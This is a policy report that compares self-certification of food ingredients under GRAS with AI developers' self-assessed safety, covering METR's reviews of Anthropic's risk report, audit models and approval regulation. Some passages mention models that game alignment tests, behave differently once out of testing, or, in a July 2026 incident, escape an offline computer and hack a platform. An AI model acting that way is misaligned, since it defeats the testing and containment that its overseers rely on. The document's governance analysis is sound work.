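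President Trump has asked for much less. In late September 2026 he invited technology executives to Washington to sign a voluntary safety pact, which he called "almost a constitution", according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself*, an Associated Press story. In December 2025 he had signed an executive order meant to curb state regulation of AI. The story describes the country as "further from governing AI systems than it was a few years ago". That is accurate about the White House's position but leaves out the laws that states have passed.

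### An outside review of Anthropic's self-assessment

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is an example of a developer's own safety case. In it, the company argues through a series of numbered claims that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low. Two of these claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the company has considered enough kinds of threat. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment.

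METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, provided a more independent review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, a reason that will weaken as models become more capable, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to its training of the models to behave well.

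The reviewers were much less satisfied with the report's argument than with its conclusion. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had also seen, in confidence, examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

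Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after the company commented, but did not change their conclusions.

METR then got closer access. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, with no company veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news editor Akinai Kanehiro (2026). But Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That may be a good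 reason. Because METR could disclose the redactions, outsiders know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it, and METR says the evidence often had several plausible interpretations.

A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic sets that threshold itself, and its risk report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. Outside review is useful even when the reviewer agrees about the danger, because a company has an obvious interest in finding that its models have not crossed its own threshold.

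Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies do not make standardized safety claims that an outsider could check, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A developer can report good scores on alignment tests, but it's hard to tell whether training merely taught the model to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence itself, so that researchers can develop standards that auditors could later use.

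### Who cites GRAS?

Hardly anyone who writes about AI governance cites GRAS against self-certification. No law review article, think-tank report, testimony or essay appears to develop it as an argument against letting AI developers certify their own models, and even a passing mention by a prominent AI author is hard to find. The comparison is therefore mostly an inference from food policy.

Food campaigners also speak of self-certification. In *RFK Jr. leaves GRAS loophole ajar*, Peter Lurie, president of the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, complains that the present system lets companies "self-certify the safety of new food chemical uses in secret". He was responding to the FDA's 2026 proposal, which he thinks would not really close the loophole. He is criticizing food regulation, so he should not count as a critic of AI self-certification.

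Writers on AI policy often discuss the FDA, but they focus on parts of its work other than GRAS. *Safe before sale*, published in 2023 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, draws on the FDA's oversight of medical products, especially devices, to argue for checks on large AI models before and after release. *Lessons from the FDA for AI*, published in 2024 by the American AI Now Institute, draws mainly on drug regulation and stresses the power an agency gains when companies need its permission to sell. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell's 2024 analysis of approval regulation for frontier AI also starts from drugs. All three treat the FDA as an agency that can keep a product off the market, which it usually cannot do with GRAS ingredients.

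General objections to self-regulation are common too. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, stresses the need to make AI companies' decisions serve the public interest. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) instead uses case studies from nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that careful documentation lowers a responsible developer's legal exposure. That is different from arguing that companies should not judge their own products.

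The best-known recent failure, Boeing's 737 MAX, also comes from aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets an aircraft maker's employees do much of the certification work on the agency's behalf. Boeing gave the plane software that could push its nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing later made the software more powerful than the original safety assessment had assumed, and the FAA staff who set pilot-training requirements were not told how widely it could operate. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

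The example is a strong warning about relying on a company's own engineers, but it is not a case of pure self-certification, because the FAA had to certify the plane and did. The crashes suggest that formal approval gives little protection when the regulator doesn't understand what it is approving. This weakens the case that a license requirement alone would make AI safe.

Meatpacking is an older example, and closer to GRAS because it concerns food. Before 1906, American packers faced little federal inspection of the meat they sold at home. Congress put federal inspectors into slaughterhouses that year, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* and a government inquiry exposed filthy conditions in Chicago's plants. The story understandably appeals to people who want AI regulation, but a meat inspector could recognize a diseased carcass, while Cotra argues that nobody yet has an equally dependable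 test for a dangerous model.

Financial audit is the closest model for the new state laws, since it relies on private firms to check other private firms. It is also a warning, because Arthur Andersen approved misleading accounts from the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies and restricted the other services those auditors could sell to their clients, but the companies still pay their auditors.

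*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) applies the auditor's standard to METR and concludes that METR would probably fail it. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges replies that METR has too few staff for that role and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

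That September verdict looks too harsh about METR's willingness to criticize, given what METR published over the next two months. The objection about authority still holds, because a bank supervisor's powers come from the law, while METR has inside access to Anthropic only as long as Anthropic agrees.

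## Where does the comparison between food ingredients and AI models hold, and where does it fail?

Suppose a company puts its new seaweed fiber in a breakfast cereal without telling the FDA, and a large AI developer in California releases a new frontier model. This section answers five questions about each, under the rules in force in December 2026. No food or AI author appears to have compared the rules this way, so the comparison is this report's inference, as are the lessons for AI below unless they are attributed to a named author.

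| | Seaweed fiber | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the safety standard? | Congress and the FDA | The developer |
| Who picks the reviewers? | The company, if it wants any | The developer, if it wants any |
| Who sees the evidence? | The main studies should be public, but the company need not say which it relied on | The public gets a summary, and much of the evidence stays with the developer |
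| Who can stop the release? | Nobody beforehand; the FDA can act later | Nobody beforehand; in Europe, the AI Office can act later |
| How does an error come to light? | Customers fall ill, or the FDA hears of the ingredient and asks questions | Users, researchers or victims notice it, or the developer reports it |

### Where the two cases match

With both food ingredients and AI models, the company that will profit from the product decides whether it is safe enough to sell. The pressure to hurry may be greater in AI. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) argues that a developer that spends longer on safety releases its models later and loses customers and investors to its rivals. Thomas writes that OpenAI responded by cutting its testing time before release. He also notes that Anthropic defended dropping a safety guarantee by saying that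 unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Both companies also choose their reviewers. A toxicologist on a food company's panel depends on the company for a fee, and METR depends on Anthropic for access. Commercial auditors would also depend on developers for fees, and with only a handful of frontier developers to work for, an auditor would have a strong reason to avoid losing one. Such a profession can also become very small, as it did in food safety, where most GRAS panels included at least one of the same ten people.

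A regulator may also not know about a product because nobody has to report it. In AI, this applies mainly to models that developers use only internally. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, contains the closest American counterpart to the voluntary GRAS notice. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it. The order rules out mandatory licensing. A developer that wants to avoid scrutiny can decline to take part, just as a food company can decline to submit a notice.

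Hiding a frontier model is harder than hiding a flour, though, because training one takes enormous computing power. Carpenter and Ezell (*An FDA for AI?*, 2024) point out that the companies supplying that power could detect training a developer had not reported. Smaller changes to a finished model are much harder to spot.

### How an AI exemption could spread

Congress wrote the GRAS exemption with ingredients like salt and vinegar in mind, but a company now claims it for a jellyfish protein. AI laws contain no list of harmless models, but their thresholds exempt some developers, and those exemptions could grow similarly.

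SB 53's main duties apply only to developers above its thresholds for training computation and revenue. As training becomes more efficient, developers can build more capable models with the same computation, so the exemption covers stronger models over time even if the law doesn't change. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, lists five major challenges, one of which is that a computing threshold may be inadequate. The revenue threshold would also exempt a company with billions of dollars from investors but no sales from the main duties, however capable its model.

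A developer might also call a new model an update. Carpenter and Ezell explain that further training, or new software built around a model, can change how dangerous it is, and that no clear line separates a modified model from a new one. If updates get lighter treatment and the developer decides what counts as an update, the developer can exempt itself. The EU's code of practice lets a developer skip outside evaluators for a model similar to one already shown to be safe, which is sensible for a minor revision but risky for anything larger.

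GRAS handles one part of this problem well because it covers only a particular use of an ingredient, such as caffeine in cola. A developer might test a model as a chatbot and later let it operate a computer and spend money without supervision. Under food law, that would count as a new use and require a new safety conclusion.

### Why a frontier model could not be GRAS

GRAS status requires published evidence and general agreement among experts, and a new frontier model would meet neither requirement. An earlier Anthropic risk report "relies substantially on non-public evidence", including internal tests and monitoring, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Even if a developer published everything, experts disagree too much about how to measure the risks to reach general agreement. If food law applied, the developer would have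 to petition for approval.

The GRAS standard, as written, is stricter than anything American law now requires of a frontier model. A food company judges its own ingredient, but against a standard it did not write, and if the ingredient fails, the food is adulterated and illegal to sell. Under SB 53, a developer both writes the standard and judges its own model against it. The developer does have less freedom in one respect, because it must publish its framework, while a food company need not disclose its judgment. But if companies misjudge their products under a fixed standard, they are at least as likely to do so under one they can rewrite.

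Toxicologists also have better tests. They commonly give animals increasing doses of a substance, find the highest dose that does no harm, and divide it by 100 to set a limit for people. AI developers have no comparable way to calculate a safety margin.

The FDA's argument from scarce staff is much weaker for AI. The agency expects companies to report thousands of existing ingredients, and the law firm Kelley Drye expects debate about whether it can handle them (*FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule*, 2026). Thomas says an industry body for frontier AI would have perhaps a dozen members. A permanent team of 50 people for each of a dozen developers would require 600 people, about 1 percent of the more than 60,000 bank examiners that Carpenter and Ezell report government agencies employed in 2022. The main difficulty would be hiring them, because Thomas notes that government pay and hiring rules discourage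 people who understand the models.

Withdrawing a model can be easier or harder than recalling food, depending on how the model was released. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off for every customer at once, while a food company has to recover what it has already shipped. But some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Anyone can then keep or retrain a copy, and the developer cannot recall it. Review after release, the main check on an ingredient that a company has itself judged safe, is of little use for these models.

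Unlike a fiber in a warehouse, a model can also cause harm before its release, so a safety check on the day of release can come too late. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that models it was testing, one of them unreleased, had broken out of a computer without internet access and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Does approval fit frontier AI?

Under approval regulation, as Carpenter and Ezell define it, a company must test its product, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step. This veto affects companies even when the regulator seldom uses it. They test more because the regulator will want more proof than they would ask of themselves, and they try to keep its trust because they will need its permission for their next product. A food company that makes its own GRAS determination has neither incentive.

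Carpenter and Ezell doubt that approval would work as well for frontier AI as it does for drugs. A drug regulator knows what it is regulating, usually a particular molecule, whereas customers and other companies can keep modifying an AI model. The regulator also knows most of what can go wrong with a drug. Liver damage, for example, is a familiar risk, and statisticians can use large trials to estimate how often it occurs. Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to some of the harms AI might do, and there may be others nobody has imagined. Testers tend to look for problems they have already thought of. The stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave well in a test and differently afterward.

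Enforcement is another difficulty. The regulator would have to know that the tests took place and that nobody was developing unreported models, at home or abroad. Drug companies don't always do what they promise either, and Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008 which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they owed the FDA. They consider enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk the greatest obstacles, but stress that better tests and policy experiments might overcome both.

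The FDA's history suggests that approval rules can help even before testing methods are mature. In 1906 Congress let the government act against bad drugs only once they were on sale. It added review before sale in 1938 and required proof of effectiveness in 1962, while scientists were still working out how to run clinical trials. *Certified Safe* recounts the disaster that led to the 1938 law. In 1937 a company's own laboratory cleared a liquid medicine after checking its flavor, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. The medicine contained a toxic chemical used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. A fairly simple approval rule could have stopped it, even without modern clinical trials.

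For AI, *Certified Safe* proposes a process modeled on aircraft certification. A developer would need permission before training a large model. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for that model, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model met each one. This answers part of the objection about undefined products, because the regulator would not need one test that suited every model. The proposal credits the process with the very low death toll in American commercial aviation, but that toll excludes the two crashes of the 737 MAX, which happened abroad after the Federal Aviation Administration had certified the plane.

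A regulator could also start where tests are most reliable. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) concedes that the drug model fits AI imperfectly but argues that hacking ability is relatively easy to measure, since a model either exploits a software flaw or doesn't. Trump's order directs the National Security Agency and other agencies to develop a classified test of this ability. The article goes too far in claiming that the order "quietly solves" the measurement problem. A test can show that a model can break into a system, but defenders want that ability too, so someone must still decide which models to hold back.

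Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that building up approval gradually is also risky. Drug regulators learned from disasters, but the worst AI disasters might be hard to recover from.

### Would an FDA for AI cost lives?

On May 6, 2026, Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, said the administration was studying a process for releasing AI models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The White House soon played down his remark, and the June order ruled out making such a process mandatory.

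*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay written in response to Hassett, argues that such a rule would kill people through delay. The FDA approved propranolol, a heart drug, three years after it became available in Europe, and took years longer to approve it for high blood pressure. The essay cites estimates that delays to this drug and others like it caused thousands of deaths a year. It argues that officials are too cautious because they are blamed when a drug does harm but not when people die waiting for one. Delaying a general-purpose model could be even worse, because it might hold up medical diagnosis, drug discovery and computer security all at once.

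Delay does have victims, but the essay exaggerates how long a review would have to take. It compares the 10 to 15 years needed to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that a model stays current. Most of a drug's development time goes into research and clinical trials, and the FDA's final review usually takes about a year or less. Even a year would be far too long for AI, but the 30 days in Trump's order would take up only about 7 to 10 percent of the time a model stays current, and the 90 days in an earlier draft about 20 to 30 percent. Customers could also keep using the previous model during the review, whereas a heart patient in the 1960s may have had nothing as good as propranolol.

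Two of the essay's other objections are not only about delay. The first is that large companies can afford compliance more easily than startups can. Thomas replies that training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars, so the cost of compliance would make little difference to who can enter the market. That reply doesn't apply to a university laboratory if the rule also covers smaller models. The second objection is that requiring permission to release a tool that produces speech may be unconstitutional, even if the review is quick.

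The most persuasive part of the essay is its question about what "proven safe" would mean and who would define it. It favors voluntary testing and shared standards. But a voluntary system cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound", as Just Security puts it. GRAS supports this point, because Quincy Bioscience could withdraw its notice and keep selling its jellyfish protein for use in food.

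### When the exemption is easier than approval

Opponents of AI licensing could also cite GRAS. Food law has required approval for additives since 1958, but companies now hardly ever petition for it because the GRAS exemption lets them sell without waiting. Congress's strict rule therefore applies to very few new ingredients, even though many of the exempted ones probably did qualify.

An AI licensing law could have the same problem. To avoid a long review, a developer could describe its model as an update, train it with slightly less computation than the threshold, or keep it in-house and sell only the work it does. The regulator might then learn less than it would from a modest reporting rule that developers followed. Legislators could reduce this risk by letting the regulator decide who is exempt and by keeping the review short enough that avoiding it isn't worth the effort.

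### Which remedies would have prevented which failures

Four remedies come up in both debates. Under disclosure, a company publishes its safety evidence. Under mandatory notice, it sends the evidence to a regulator but does not have to wait for a reply. Under independent review, experts assess the evidence, and the company can neither choose nor dismiss them. Under approval, the company cannot sell until the regulator agrees. The table gives a necessarily speculative judgment on whether each remedy would have prevented each of five failures in the GRAS record.

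| Failure | Disclosure | Mandatory notice | Independent review | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tara flour went on sale with little safety data | Perhaps, if someone had read the file | Perhaps, if the FDA had replied in time | Probably | Yes |
| Quincy withdrew its notice and kept selling | No | Not by itself | Only if binding | Yes |
| A panel mostly ignored the alcohol in caffeinated drinks | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps | Probably |
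| The same few experts sat on most company panels | No | No | Yes | Partly, since companies would still supply the studies |
| For decades nobody reconsidered partially hydrogenated oils | No | No | Only if repeated | Only if approvals expired |

Disclosure takes little effort, but it works only if someone competent reads the evidence and has the power to act on it. A New York bill would require companies to disclose safety data for GRAS substances already in food, which the FDA's proposal would not. The bill was awaiting the governor's signature in August, according to CSPI (2026). AI developers cannot publish everything, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could be dangerous. They would have to give some of their evidence to a regulator in confidence.

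Mandatory notice helps most when the regulator doesn't know that a product exists. But notice can come too late, and the FDA's proposal includes no waiting period. American merger law offers a compromise, since companies planning a large merger must notify the government and then usually wait 30 days. A waiting period would matter more for AI than for food, because a notice that arrives on the day a developer publishes a model's weights comes too late for the regulator to stop the release.

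Thomas proposes independent review by an industry body with compulsory membership, supervised by a government agency. He bases it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American securities firms. The AI body could require tests before release and suspend a model that broke its rules. Each developer would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors. The food industry already has a milder version, the flavor association's expert panel, but no government supervisor has power over the panel's rules, and it approved seven flavorings that the government later banned. Thomas accepts that the industry might capture the AI body, but argues that every form of regulation carries this risk and that government supervision would limit it.

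Requiring approval would have prevented more of these failures than any other remedy, but it would also have delayed many ingredients that raised no concerns at the FDA. About four in five of the GRAS notices closed by March 2025 ended with the FDA having no questions, and an approval rule would have made all of those companies wait. A one-time approval also would not have dealt with partially hydrogenated oils, because the evidence against them built up while they were already in use. A model's risks can change much faster, as users connect it to new tools and find new ways to misuse it, so an AI license would need to expire or require repeat testing.
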